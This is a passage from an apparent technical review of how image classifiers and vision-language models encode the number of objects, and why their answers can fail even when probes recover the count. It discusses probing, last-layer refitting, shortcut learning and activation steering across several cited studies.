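Centres two standard deviations apart give an overlap of 0.61, and centres four apart give 0.14. Training on ImageNet increased the angle and reduced the overlap in all twelve designs. The table shows four of these designs, with the value for random weights first.

| Network | Accuracy on proportion under conflict | Principal angle | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.9% → 60.6% | 5.8° → 31.6° | 0.28 → 0.08 |
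| ResNet-50 | 49.9% → 82.4% | 0.4° → 24.9° | 0.69 → 0.11 |
| ViT-Base | 61.9% → 95.0% | 17.8° → 20.6° | 0.19 → 0.07 |
| Swin-T | 60.6% → 86.2% | 22.3° → 38.4° | 0.25 → 0.09 |

After training, ViT had the highest accuracy of the four, although its angle was the smallest and had grown by less than three degrees. Its overlap was the lowest. The angles are still far from 90°. At Swin's 38.4°, a step along the closest proportion direction moves the embedding 78% as far along a number direction (cos 38.4° = 0.78). The figures for ViT and Swin come from one network each.

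Such comparisons do not show that the arrangement causes the accuracy, and Fu and colleagues describe their probing results as correlational for this reason. Cho and colleagues edited the activations of the twelve trained networks while leaving the weights and pictures unchanged. In one set, they changed the angle by up to 15° in either direction and kept the overlap nearly constant. In another, they multiplied the spread of each group around its own average by factors from 0.25 to 4, which changes the overlap but not the angle.

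After each edit, they measured how accurately newly fitted linear decoders recovered number and proportion, and how much worse a decoder for one quantity performed when they removed the other quantity's subspace from the activations.

| Edit | Decoding accuracy | Damage from removing the other quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Larger angle | Almost unchanged | Less |
| More overlap | Lower | More |

A linear decoder can therefore estimate number accurately even when the network's number code depends heavily on another quantity. In the unedited networks, the decoder's average error was almost the same for ImageNet-trained Swin (1.44 dots) and ViT (1.40 dots). Removing the proportion subspace raised the error by 0.21 dots for Swin and by 1.28 for ViT. The decoder's error on the unedited networks would not have revealed this difference, and neither would an ordered plot.

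The edits are limited evidence about what the networks do. Cho and colleagues had to know which combination of number and proportion each picture showed to change the overlap, and moving embeddings towards the average of their own group almost automatically makes them easier to classify. They also measured the effects on decoders they had fitted themselves, not on the networks' own answers.

The separation required neither category labels nor photographs. An AlexNet trained on unlabelled photographs reached an angle of 46.8° and an overlap of 0.07, and one trained on computer-generated geometric patterns did better, with 58.3° and 0.05. But an AlexNet trained on photographs with shuffled labels reached only 1.8° and 0.57, worse than with random weights. Training can therefore worsen the arrangement as well as improve it, and nobody has measured which happened to the Swin networks that learned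 "few" and "many" from 400 pictures.

An AlexNet trained on random noise does not fit the pattern. Its overlap was much greater than the ImageNet version's (0.56 against 0.08), yet it was more accurate when white-dot count and proportion conflicted (72.5% against 60.6%). It was less accurate when the cues agreed (52.3% against 78.9%) and overall (56.4% against 75.2%), and its decoders for number and proportion did no better than always guessing the middle value. Cho and colleagues leave the cause open. A mild tendency to choose the picture with fewer white dots would raise accuracy on conflict pairs and lower it on the others, since that choice is right whenever the cues conflict and wrong whenever they agree. Success on conflict pairs alone therefore does not prove that a network has a better representation.

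Proportion is also a different confound from white area, which is the one at issue in the Swin figure. Cho and colleagues controlled for area in a separate test on AlexNet. They fitted a number readout to the original pictures, froze it, and applied it to new pictures in which total dot area rose with number, was balanced across numbers, or fell as number rose. The readout was more accurate with the trained networks than with the untrained ones in all three cases. This is close to the test required to interpret the Swin figure, because a readout that relied on area would make errors when area fell as number rose. But these AlexNets were trained on 1.3 million photographs, and a Swin trained only on white circles of constant total area may have learned something quite different.

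### Whether language makes a difference

Number words could help a network represent number more precisely by giving sets of equal number a common label. Rivière, Jones and colleagues tested this idea on existing models in *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?* (2025). They compared five CLIP models, whose vision encoders learn to match pictures with captions, with four plain vision transformers trained to classify images. For each number of dots or rectangles, they took ten pairs of pictures with the same number and ten pairs with different numbers.

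The class-token embeddings of each pair of pictures were compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. If every activation grew in proportion to white area, the similarity would therefore be 1 for any two pictures, even if their white areas differed.

After a statistical correction for differences in area, pairs of pictures with the same number of items were more similar by 0.016 on average. In a separate analysis, the similarity between two pictures fell by about 0.002 for each additional item by which they differed. Sensitivity to number grew towards the later layers in both kinds of model. Area also had its own effect, so the embeddings reflected both quantities. Rivière and colleagues did not correct for total outline, so it is unclear how much of the remaining effect is due to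 number.

The caption-trained models were slightly more sensitive to number than the plain vision transformers. Their gap in similarity between same-number and different-number pairs was 0.006 larger, and each item of difference lowered similarity by 0.0008 more. But they had also learned from about two billion captioned images, while the others had learned from about 14 million images. If more data had made them more sensitive to every visual quantity, they should also have been more sensitive to area. Overall they were not, and for rectangles the plain vision transformers were more sensitive to area. Data volume alone is therefore a less likely explanation, but Rivière and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about language because they had no control over how the models were built and trained. They also included no untrained models, so it is unclear how much of the sensitivity common to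 both groups came from training.

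## How a classifier can ignore an order that its embeddings contain

Suppose Swin's embeddings of the Constant Size pictures are ordered by number. The argument's second premise is that this order would be enough to tell few circles from many. But the claim that embeddings "could in theory support" this skill is incomplete until we specify which readouts are allowed.

To test whether embeddings support the skill, we can first choose a set of pictures and a class of readouts. We can then say the embeddings support the skill if some readout in that class gives the right answer for nearly all new pictures from the set. Allowing more readouts makes this claim weaker, and including more kinds of pictures makes it stronger.

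### Four strengths of the claim

| Claim | Readouts allowed | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Any function | One stimulus type |
| Linear readout | A weighted sum fitted to that type | One stimulus type |
| Fixed readout | A single weighted sum for all types | All types |
| Own head | The weighted sum that training produced | All types |

Each claim implies the ones above it. Presence is almost trivial. The pixels determine the number of circles, so some function of the embedding recovers that number unless the network gives the same embedding to pictures with different numbers of circles. Even a network that scrambled its input without losing information would satisfy this claim.

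An ordered chain of clusters makes a linear readout likely. If each of the seven clusters is treated as a point, a flat boundary can separate one and two from six and seven unless the segment joining one and two crosses the segment joining six and seven. In a space of many dimensions, two segments almost never cross. This holds even for a bent chain. If the clusters lie evenly along three quarters of a circle, a straight line through the cluster for four and the circle's centre separates one, two and three from five, six and seven. Reading off the exact number is harder, because the cluster for six is farther from that line than the cluster for seven. Telling few from many therefore requires much less of an embedding than counting does, although the width of real clusters could still prevent the separation.

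The transfer test requires a fixed readout to work across stimulus types, and an ordered plot of one type is no evidence that it will. Measurements by Cho and colleagues show how poorly a classifier can transfer even when the embeddings are ordered. They trained a linear classifier to pick the picture with more dots, using only pictures in which less than half the dots were white. They then tested it unchanged on pictures in which more than half were white, and repeated the test in the other direction. For proportion, they transferred a classifier between pictures of 1 to 15 dots and pictures of 16 to 30. The table gives the accuracy for Swin-T, where chance is 50%.

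| Task | Random weights | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Larger number, fitted and tested on the full range | 86.5% | 96.4% |
| Larger number, moved to new proportions | 75.8% | 91.0% |
| Larger proportion, fitted and tested on the full range | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| Larger proportion, moved to new numbers | 86.4% | 84.1% |

ImageNet training made proportion easier to decode over the full range but slightly harder to decode with a classifier trained on another range. Number became easier to decode in both cases. Each column comes from a single network, so the small drop for proportion may not be reliable, but better decoding clearly doesn't guarantee better transfer.

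### A worked example with two coordinates

An invented example shows how a head can fail on perfectly ordered embeddings. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, the number of circles N and their radius r in pixels. The training pictures have a constant total area, equal to that of one circle with a radius of 40, so r = 40/√N. The head answers "many" when the score

s = (N − 4) − w(r − 22.3)

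is above zero. The weight w determines how much radius counts relative to number, and 22.3 is halfway between the radii for two and six circles.

| Circles | Radius | N − 4 | r − 22.3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | −3 | 17.7 | −3 − 17.7w |
| 2 | 28.3 | −2 | 6.0 | −2 − 6.0w |
| 6 | 16.3 | 2 | −6.0 | 2 + 6.0w |
| 7 | 15.1 | 3 | −7.2 | 3 + 7.2w |

For any w ≥ 0, the score is negative for one and two circles and positive for six and seven. All these heads fit the training set perfectly, and they classify new pictures of the same type identically.

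If every circle has a radius of 20, as in Constant Size, the score becomes N − 4 + 2.3w. The answer then switches from "few" to "many" at N = 4 − 2.3w.

| w | Switch at | Answers for 1, 2, 6 and 7 circles | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | few, few, many, many | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | few, few, many, many | 0% |
| 1 | 1.7 | few, many, many, many | 25% |
| 2 | −0.6 | many, many, many, many | 50% |

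Once w exceeds about 1.3, the head classifies every picture as "many", the all-or-none pattern seen in the circle experiment. The embeddings are the same in every row and are perfectly ordered by number.

The head in this example does use number, since its score rises by exactly one with each added circle, whatever the value of w. Only the cut-off is wrong for circles of this size, and subtracting 2.3w from the score would correct it without changing either weight. A head that used only radius, with the score 22.3 − r, would also fit the training set perfectly and answer "many" to every test picture. But it would give all of them a score of 2.3, so no new cut-off could separate them.

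The radius-only head fits Kajić and Nematzadeh's suggestion that the classifier does not use the dimensions that distinguish the numbers. A misplaced cut-off would produce the same answers. Plotting the difference between the head's "many" and "few" totals against the number of circles would distinguish the two explanations without new training. Kajić and Nematzadeh report only the share of "many" answers, which would be the same under both.

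### Why training may settle on the wrong weight

Shortcut learning is reliance on a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. It can occur even when the shortcut does not improve accuracy. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that linear models trained in the standard way can depend more on a shortcut than on a stable feature, even when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly, as N does for the training pictures in the example.

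This happens because training continues after every answer is right. Gradient descent on the usual loss keeps increasing the scores, and the boundary slowly approaches the max-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap to the nearest training points. In the example, the nearest points on either side are two circles at (2, 28.3) and six circles at (6, 16.3), which differ by 4 in number and by 12 in radius. The boundary with the widest gap is perpendicular to the line joining them, which gives w = 12/4 = 3. The switch on the test pictures would then be at 4 − 6.9 = −2.9 circles, so the head would answer "many" to all of them.

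This result depends on the units. If the embedding held the radius in tens of pixels, the two points would differ by only 1.2 in that coordinate. The max-margin head would then correspond to w = 0.03 in the original formula, and the switch would be at 3.9, almost exactly where it should be. Transfer therefore depends on how strongly the embedding varies with radius compared with number, even though rescaling doesn't change the information in either coordinate.

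Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the general rule. If λₖ is the variance of the embeddings along their kth principal direction, and vₖ is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of one, the max-margin solution minimises

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

among all classifiers that keep every training point at least a fixed distance from the boundary. Weight on a direction with a large variance costs little, so the classifier relies on it more. Adding a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, has a similar effect. Kajić and Nematzadeh trained all their networks with such a penalty.

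Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the embeddings before fitting a classifier, so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. In the two-coordinate example, with equal numbers of pictures for each anchor number, whitening moves the switch on the test pictures to about 4.2. Holstege and colleagues also tried it in a simulation with 1,000 training examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. Accuracy without the shortcut's help was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. Beyond that point it fell, but stayed well above the standard method's. Whitening might help the circle networks less, because they had 400 training pictures and, in Swin's case, 768 activations.

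The max-margin account may not describe the Swin well. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained last layers for ten times the usual number of steps and found that the weights were still some way from the max-margin solution. The 5,000 steps in the circle experiment may have been far too few for that solution to matter. The theory also assumes fixed embeddings, whereas training changed the Swin's embeddings together with its head and could have amplified radius, number or both.

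### Refitting the last layer

If the head is at fault and the embeddings are sound, a new head should restore the skill. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) base a method on this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network as usual, freeze everything except the head, and replace the head with a new one fitted to a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

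The main test was Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. The network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, but in 95% of the training images the background matches the type of bird. Performance is usually measured by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately. Refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Another test used photographs of celebrities, in which blond men were rare, and the task was to recognise blond hair. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

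In Constant Area pictures, radius always predicts the label, so a closer comparison is with their experiments in which the shortcut was perfect. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognise in its bottom half, and in training both halves always matched the label. The networks, which had not been pretrained on photographs, relied entirely on the top half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0% when the halves disagreed. Yet a linear classifier fitted to the frozen features identified the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, and with lower accuracy when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

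A network's answers can therefore be completely wrong while a feature that would correct them is linearly decodable. But the car and truck images show that the feature may not be decodable when the shortcut is perfect and much easier to learn. Nobody has measured whether the difficulty of counting circles, relative to judging the size of one, is closer to that of recognising a second digit or recognising a truck.

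Hill and colleagues varied the number of exceptions to the shortcut, from 5% as many images as the common combinations to equally many, in both the original training set and the set used to refit the last layer. Refitting substantially improved worst-group accuracy only if exceptions were better represented in the refitting set than in the original training set. Fitting a new last layer to new Constant Area pictures would therefore not test Swin's embeddings, because radius would predict the label in those pictures too.

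Even with suitable data, refitting the last layer cannot correct faults in the layers before it. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, whereas people classify by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures without their natural texture. On images whose shape and texture conflict, this raised the share of the network's decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same training pictures reached 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that the refitted networks could still depend on spurious features.

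Some tasks need several steps of processing, and a failure at any step can be mistaken for a fault in the classification head. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) studied vision transformers that had to judge whether two objects were the same. In the networks that did well, early layers mostly exchanged information within each object, and later layers compared the objects. Networks with poor object representations could fail to learn the comparison. When the researchers corrected those representations, the networks could compare two objects but still struggled to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. If Swin's early layers separated circles of an unfamiliar size badly, a new head would receive little usable information.

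### Counting from frozen features

In *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)* (CVPR Findings, 2026), Aota, Hashimoto and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 and four vision transformers that had been trained on large image collections but had not learned to count. They froze these networks and fitted a new readout, a small network with 128 hidden units, to estimate the number of objects from the frozen features. They repeated this with random weights. The table gives the average error, in objects, from the last block of one of the transformers, a ViT-Base.

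| Objects to count | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Discs with a radius of 5 pixels | 1.24 | 12.01 |
| Discs with a radius of 15 pixels | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Discs with a radius of 50 pixels | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Only the squares among squares and hexagons | 0.83 | 5.02 |
| All squares and hexagons together | 0.86 | 0.23 |

Pretraining helped with very small discs and with counting one shape but not the other. The random network did better on the remaining tasks. If all the discs are the same size, the readout may need only a random network's average response to white. The same may be true of the Constant Size pictures, so a successful readout from Swin's embeddings of them would be weak evidence that training taught the network anything about number.

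Counting by colour gave mixed results. In *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)*, the error in counting red discs among blue ones was 1.10 using the second stage of the pretrained ResNet-50 and 10.90 using the same stage with random weights. Most of the vision transformers did better with random weights than with pretrained ones.

The study also tested a fixed readout on images with a different arrangement of objects. A readout trained on ResNet-50's third stage to count hexagons scattered evenly over the image had an average error of 0.78 on new images of that kind and 1.03 when the objects were concentrated in the centre. With the fourth and last stage, the errors were 1.65 and 2.06. Information about number can thus be easier to read before the last stage than after it, so testing only the final embedding may underestimate what a network has computed.

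The error depended heavily on the size of the readout. When the task was to count only the discs with a radius of 20 among others with a radius of 25, the error from the ViT-Base's fourth block was 8.08 with 128 hidden units and 1.79 with 1,024. The features were identical, so whether they "support" this skill depends on how large a readout is allowed. With random weights, the larger readout reduced the error only from 10.32 to 8.11, so size alone cannot account for most of the earlier improvement.

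### How much a probe can learn by itself

Without a comparison like the one with random weights, it would be hard to tell whether the features already contained the number of discs or the larger readout had learned to compute it. Restricting probes to weighted sums reduces this risk but does not remove it. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 400 points however two labels are assigned to them, even at random, unless the points happen to line up in special ways. A linear probe can therefore correctly classify all 400 pictures it was fitted to even if the embeddings have no order, so only its accuracy on new pictures is evidence of one.

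Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a further check for probes of language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers, and more selective.

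Researchers still use such controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes recovered the parity of a sequence from a network's activations almost without error, while control probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Where linear probes had done poorly, the study also fitted a probe with a hidden layer. This is a useful check because a linear probe can miss information that a slightly more flexible one would find, but the probe with a hidden layer generally did even worse.

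A control task for the circles could give each number a random label, for example "A" for one, four and six circles and "B" for the rest. If the embeddings formed a straight line in order of number, a linear probe would fail, because it can split a line at only one point. But if each number had its own direction in the embedding space, the probe could learn any such labels, and its selectivity would be low even though the embeddings encoded number well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its method was right 74.5% of the time on random labels for words, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the study suggested the opposite. The paper considers the explanation that representations can contain the information needed for a random task.

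### A refit for the Swin network

Kajić and Nematzadeh do not report refitting the Swin's head, although this would take little computation. A refit would test different claims depending on which pictures were used.

| New head fitted to | Tested on | What success would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Size | New Constant Size pictures | A linear readout, possibly of white area or outline |
| Constant Size and Constant Circumference | New pictures of both types | One readout for two types that area, outline or radius alone cannot explain |
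| Constant Size and Constant Circumference | Vary Size | A fixed readout that also works on an unfamiliar type |

Combining the two types works because none of those three properties changes with number in the same way in both types. Fitting the same heads to an untrained Swin would show how much of any success is due to Swin's training.

If a separate head worked for each type of picture but no single head worked for both, the order by number would lie along a different direction for each type. The plot for each type could still look perfectly ordered. The failure to transfer would come from the embeddings themselves, because no other weighting of them would have let the original head work for both types.

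## Vision-language models that encode a count and answer wrongly

Swin computes its answer from its final embedding with a single weighted sum, but a vision-language model has many more steps between the vision encoder's embeddings and the answer. A small connecting network first converts these embeddings, called image tokens, into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question together through dozens of layers (64 in Qwen3-VL-32B). At the last position of the prompt, a linear map called the language head scores every entry in the vocabulary, and the model outputs the highest-scoring entry.

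A count can get lost at many points along this path. In 2026 several groups tried to find out where, by using probes and by intervening on the activations to see whether the answer changed.

### Detecting stones and knowing their number

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small model from a two-layer vision transformer and a two-layer language model, and controlled all of its training. They first taught the language model to count a given letter in strings of 361 characters, up to a count of 99. Then they taught the whole model to count the black stones in pictures of 19 × 19 Go boards, with at most 49 of them on a board. The boards also held white stones, whose number differed from the number of black stones by up to 30, so the total number of stones did not determine the answer. Each stone filled exactly one patch.

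The trained model counted letters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49. On boards with 50 to 99 stones its accuracy was 0%, although it gave those numbers correctly when counting letters. Its wrong answers were mostly 49, small numbers such as 5 and 6, or empty replies. Its accuracy on letters also fell sharply from 100 on, so the model had not learned a general rule for counting in text either.

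To test whether the vision encoder was at fault, Pang and colleagues fitted a linear probe that decides, for a single patch, whether it contains a black stone. They then added up its decisions:

N = Σᵢ f(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the encoder's output for patch i, and f(zᵢ) is 1 for a black stone and 0 otherwise. The probe learned only from boards with up to 49 stones, yet N was exact on boards with up to 120.

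The researchers conclude that the encoder represents quantity far beyond its training range, but they do the adding themselves. A patch with a black stone looks the same on a board of 10 stones as on a board of 110, so it is unsurprising that the detector works on both. A weighted sum of the raw pixels could probably do as well, since a black stone is darker than a white one or an empty point. The result shows that the encoder does not confuse stones on crowded boards, but it does not show that the encoder or the language model represents how many there are.

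The same doubt applies to a separate set of probes that Pang and colleagues used to follow the information through the layers. At each of the model's four layers, a linear classifier trained on boards with up to 49 stones was 100% accurate on boards with 50 to 99. They infer that the exact number is still present just before the language head. But a classifier with one label per number could not have answered 75 if its training stopped at 49, so these probes presumably detected individual stones too. If so, each stone stays marked at its own position up to the last layer, and the model may not hold the total in any single activation.

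A comparison task gives better evidence because the model has to do the combining itself. Pang and colleagues trained it to judge whether a board and a string contained equal numbers of stones and letters, again with no more than 49 stones. Beyond 49, its accuracy stayed above 70% at first, then declined, and was at chance above 99. (The paper's introduction gives an example of a successful comparison with 110 stones, which its own results contradict.) Something in the model must therefore keep growing with the number of stones even after the model can no longer name that number. It need not be an exact count, because a rough estimate would be enough if the unequal pairs were as far apart as 75 stones and 40 letters.

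The intervention in this study is convincing only over a limited range. Pang and colleagues masked the tokens of one to five stones that the detector had found, so that the language model could no longer attend to them. The answer fell by exactly the number of stones masked in nearly every case with up to four masked, and in about three quarters of cases with five. The model evidently counts from these tokens. However, all these boards had fewer than 50 stones, and the model had counted every board correctly before masking. The same test on a board of 75 stones would have shown whether the wrong answers depend on the stones at all.

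Pang and colleagues attribute the failure to a "fractured magnitude", in which the model has separate number systems for pictures and text and cannot translate between them for numbers it has never seen paired. As evidence, they report that the attention heads (attention steps that run in parallel within each layer) needed for counting stones did not overlap with those needed for counting letters in 73.58% of 6,400 cases. But according to their list of settings, the language model has only four heads. If each task depended on one head picked at random, the two heads would differ in 75% of cases.

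The pattern also appeared in a large model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond five stones and was close to zero by 15, though it counted letters much better. When the researchers again summed a per-token readout, the total differed from the true number by less than 0.1 on average.

### How the total travels through the language model

Other experiments suggest that some models do form a total. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* describes replacing the activations of one to three objects in a target picture of simple shapes with the activations of objects from a source picture. If an object's activations encoded only the presence of an object, the swap should not change the model's answer. If they also carry a total from the source picture, the answer should be the larger of the source's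 total and the number of untouched objects in the target. For example, if the source has seven objects and the target has four, the predicted answer after swapping one object is 7, although the target still has only four objects.

Qwen2.5-VL gave the predicted number an average probability of 0.74 after one object was swapped and 0.86 after three were. For InternVL3.5, the figures were 0.39 and 0.58, or 0.57 and 0.75 when the question came after the picture. Unlike a stone detector, the swaps show that the activations at one object's position can hold a number that describes the whole picture, and that this number can override what the rest of the picture contains.

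Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, used a similar swap to find which layers matter in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made 100 pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of black dots, such as three and five. While the model processed one picture, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other and checked whether the answer changed to the other picture's number.

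| Layers (of 28) | Where the count has most influence on the answer |
|---|---|
| Before 15 | Image tokens |
| 15 to 22 | Moves from the image tokens to the last position of the prompt |
| 23 | Peak influence of the last position |
| 27 and 28 | The correct number becomes the top candidate for the answer |

The number has to pass from many image tokens to one position within about eight layers. Probes of the vision encoder would not detect a fault in that transfer. But the swaps trace the number's path only when it reaches the answer, so they do not show where it is lost when the model is wrong.

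Che and colleagues also offer evidence that these models do not always encode the count well. They drew t-SNE maps of the model's activations for the dot pictures. Pictures with zero to four dots formed isolated clusters, and the clusters for larger numbers overlapped more and more. The model also makes more errors with larger numbers, and they attribute the errors to this overlap. Their maps are subject to the same distortions as the Swin figure, but they suggest the opposite conclusion because the clusters blur where the answers get worse. Che and colleagues also warn that, with simple synthetic pictures, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything. High probe accuracy on such pictures is therefore weak evidence of what the language model does with them.

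### Similar encoders and different answers

Comparing whole models is another way to separate the encoder from what follows it. Fu and colleagues showed seven models 10,800 pictures of 1 to 100 objects and had them choose the count from twelve numbers. They also tested how well the language part of each model orders numbers without a picture. They gave it the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100 and took the activations of the twelfth layer. They then used a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect order, to measure how closely the first principal component of those activations followed the order of the numbers.

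| Model | Counting accuracy | Rank correlation for numbers in text |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 15.6% | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 20.4% | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.2% | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.3% | 0.94 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.2% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.0% | 0.92 |

Linear probes could recover number from the vision encoders of both strong and weak models. In the later layers of the language model, the strong models kept this information, but the weak ones lost it rapidly towards the output.

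The two InternVL3 models are the most informative pair. Both use the InternViT vision encoder, but accuracy rises from 15.6% with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters to 77.2% with one of 7 billion. The correlation between counting accuracy and number order in text is weaker evidence, because the stronger models are mostly newer and larger, so nearly any measure of quality would correlate with counting accuracy. The worst counter in the table also has a better number order than the two next-worst.

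The signal that the probes found in all the encoders could be total area rather than number. Fu and colleagues fitted the probes to pictures of dots that were all the same size, so total area grew with number, as it does in the Constant Size pictures. Area seems less likely to explain the answers of the four strongest models, which were right 79.1% of the time when total area was the same for every number and 77.8% of the time when it was not.

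Vision-language models can also encode a visual difference without changing their answers in tasks other than counting. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and chose 83 questions where this barely changed the output of Qwen3-VL-8B. On these questions, linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answers changed on only 2 to 11% of the questions. The choice of questions explains the low figure for Qwen3-VL-8B, but not for the other five models. But detecting a blur is easier than extracting the answer to a question, so the probes do not show that the encoders held the information the models needed.

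### Steering a model towards the right number

The number of objects in a picture may be encoded at the position where the model writes its answer and still not determine that answer. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for this in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using pictures of one to nine coloured shapes. They fitted one probe for the true count and another for the model's own answer, both at the last position of the prompt. The probe for the true count scored best in fairly early layers, while the probe for the model's answer scored best only near the last layer.

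El-Shangiti and colleagues then tested whether the two probes use the same directions in activation space. Each probe has one list of weights per number, and together these lists span a subspace. They scored the alignment of the two subspaces from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The score was close to 0 for nonlinear probes and higher, but still limited, for linear ones. They conclude that the models encode the correct count but connect it only weakly to the answer.

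Low alignment is hard to interpret without a baseline. With 936 training pictures per probe and so many activations as inputs, very different weights can fit the same labels equally well. On two of the four picture sets, Qwen3-VL-8B was right more than 90% of the time, so its two probes were trained on nearly identical labels, and any misalignment between them could hardly explain its errors. Fitting two probes for the true count to different halves of the pictures would show how much alignment to expect when both probes target the same quantity.

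El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. For a picture with true count y and model answer ŷ, they used

d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

x′ = x + α · RMS(x) · d

where x is the list of activations at the last position, w_y and w_ŷ are the true-count probe's weights for the two numbers, RMS(x) is the typical size of an activation, and α sets the strength. If a picture has six shapes and the model answers "four", d points from the probe's weights for four towards its weights for six.

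In InternVL2-1B, the only model steered, steering raised accuracy from about 27% to about 46% on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 percentage points on two other sets. Steering along random directions at the same strength did nothing or made the answers worse, and so did steering too strongly along the chosen direction.

The direction therefore affects the answer. But the formula contains y, the true count, which the researchers took from the labels. Getting the right answer by pushing the model towards it shows control over the output but is no evidence that the model already had the number. Even with the true count supplied, the model was wrong on more than half of the mixed pictures. A fairer test would replace y with the count that the probe predicts from the activations for each picture. If accuracy rose as much, the correction would have come from information inside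 the model.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not require the true count at test time. They trained an error detector on the activations, and when it predicted a mistake, they told the model that its answer was "definitely wrong" and asked again. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and by 15.6 at most. The detector contributed little to the largest gain, from 34.6% to 50.2% for InternVL2-4B, because asking again about every picture gave 50.9%. The detector did matter for other models. Asking InternVL2-1B again about every mixed picture lowered its accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, while asking again only about the flagged ones raised it to 31.8%.

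El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect that the detectors fitted to the vision encoder respond to crowded pictures, on which the models make more mistakes, rather than to the mistakes themselves. A detector in the language model could partly work the same way.

### Two linear readouts of the same state

The closest parallel to the Swin case comes from video. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) asked video language models how many times an action repeats, with counts from 1 to 20. They used about 32,000 clips of people exercising and 10,000 drawn clips in which one thing changes periodically, such as a flashing disc or a swinging pendulum.

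They took the activations after the final layer at the last position of the prompt, which are the input to the language head, and fitted a 20-output linear classifier to them using 1,000 labelled clips. The language head is also linear, apart from a normalisation step, so both are linear readouts of the same state, as Swin's own head and a refitted one would be. The table gives the average error, in repetitions, on sets with the same number of clips for each count.

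| Clips | Model | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Exercise | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Drawn | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Drawn | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.77 | 0.59 |

Always answering "10" would give an error of 5.0, and three of the four sets of answers had larger errors than that. The models favoured certain numbers whatever the clip showed. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared only the scores for the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL favoured "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 favoured "eighteen".

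Longer exercise clips tend to contain more repetitions, so the probe's estimates might have reflected duration rather than the count. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal corrected for duration in Cosmos-Reason2, the probe's estimates still had a correlation of 0.71 with the true number of repetitions, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers. The drawn clips don't have this problem because they all last four seconds.

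The drawn clips have a different problem, which is that some contain more cycles than the model receives frames. At the study's standard settings, the model receives 16 frames of a four-second clip, too few to show each of 20 cycles. Yet the probes were off by only about 0.6 even for 14 to 20 cycles. They presumably recognise the pattern that the sampling produces for each number, much as a spoked wheel on film seems to turn at a speed that depends on its real one. That pattern carries information about number, but the model cannot have obtained it by counting cycles, so failing to translate it into a number word is hardly a fault in the language head.

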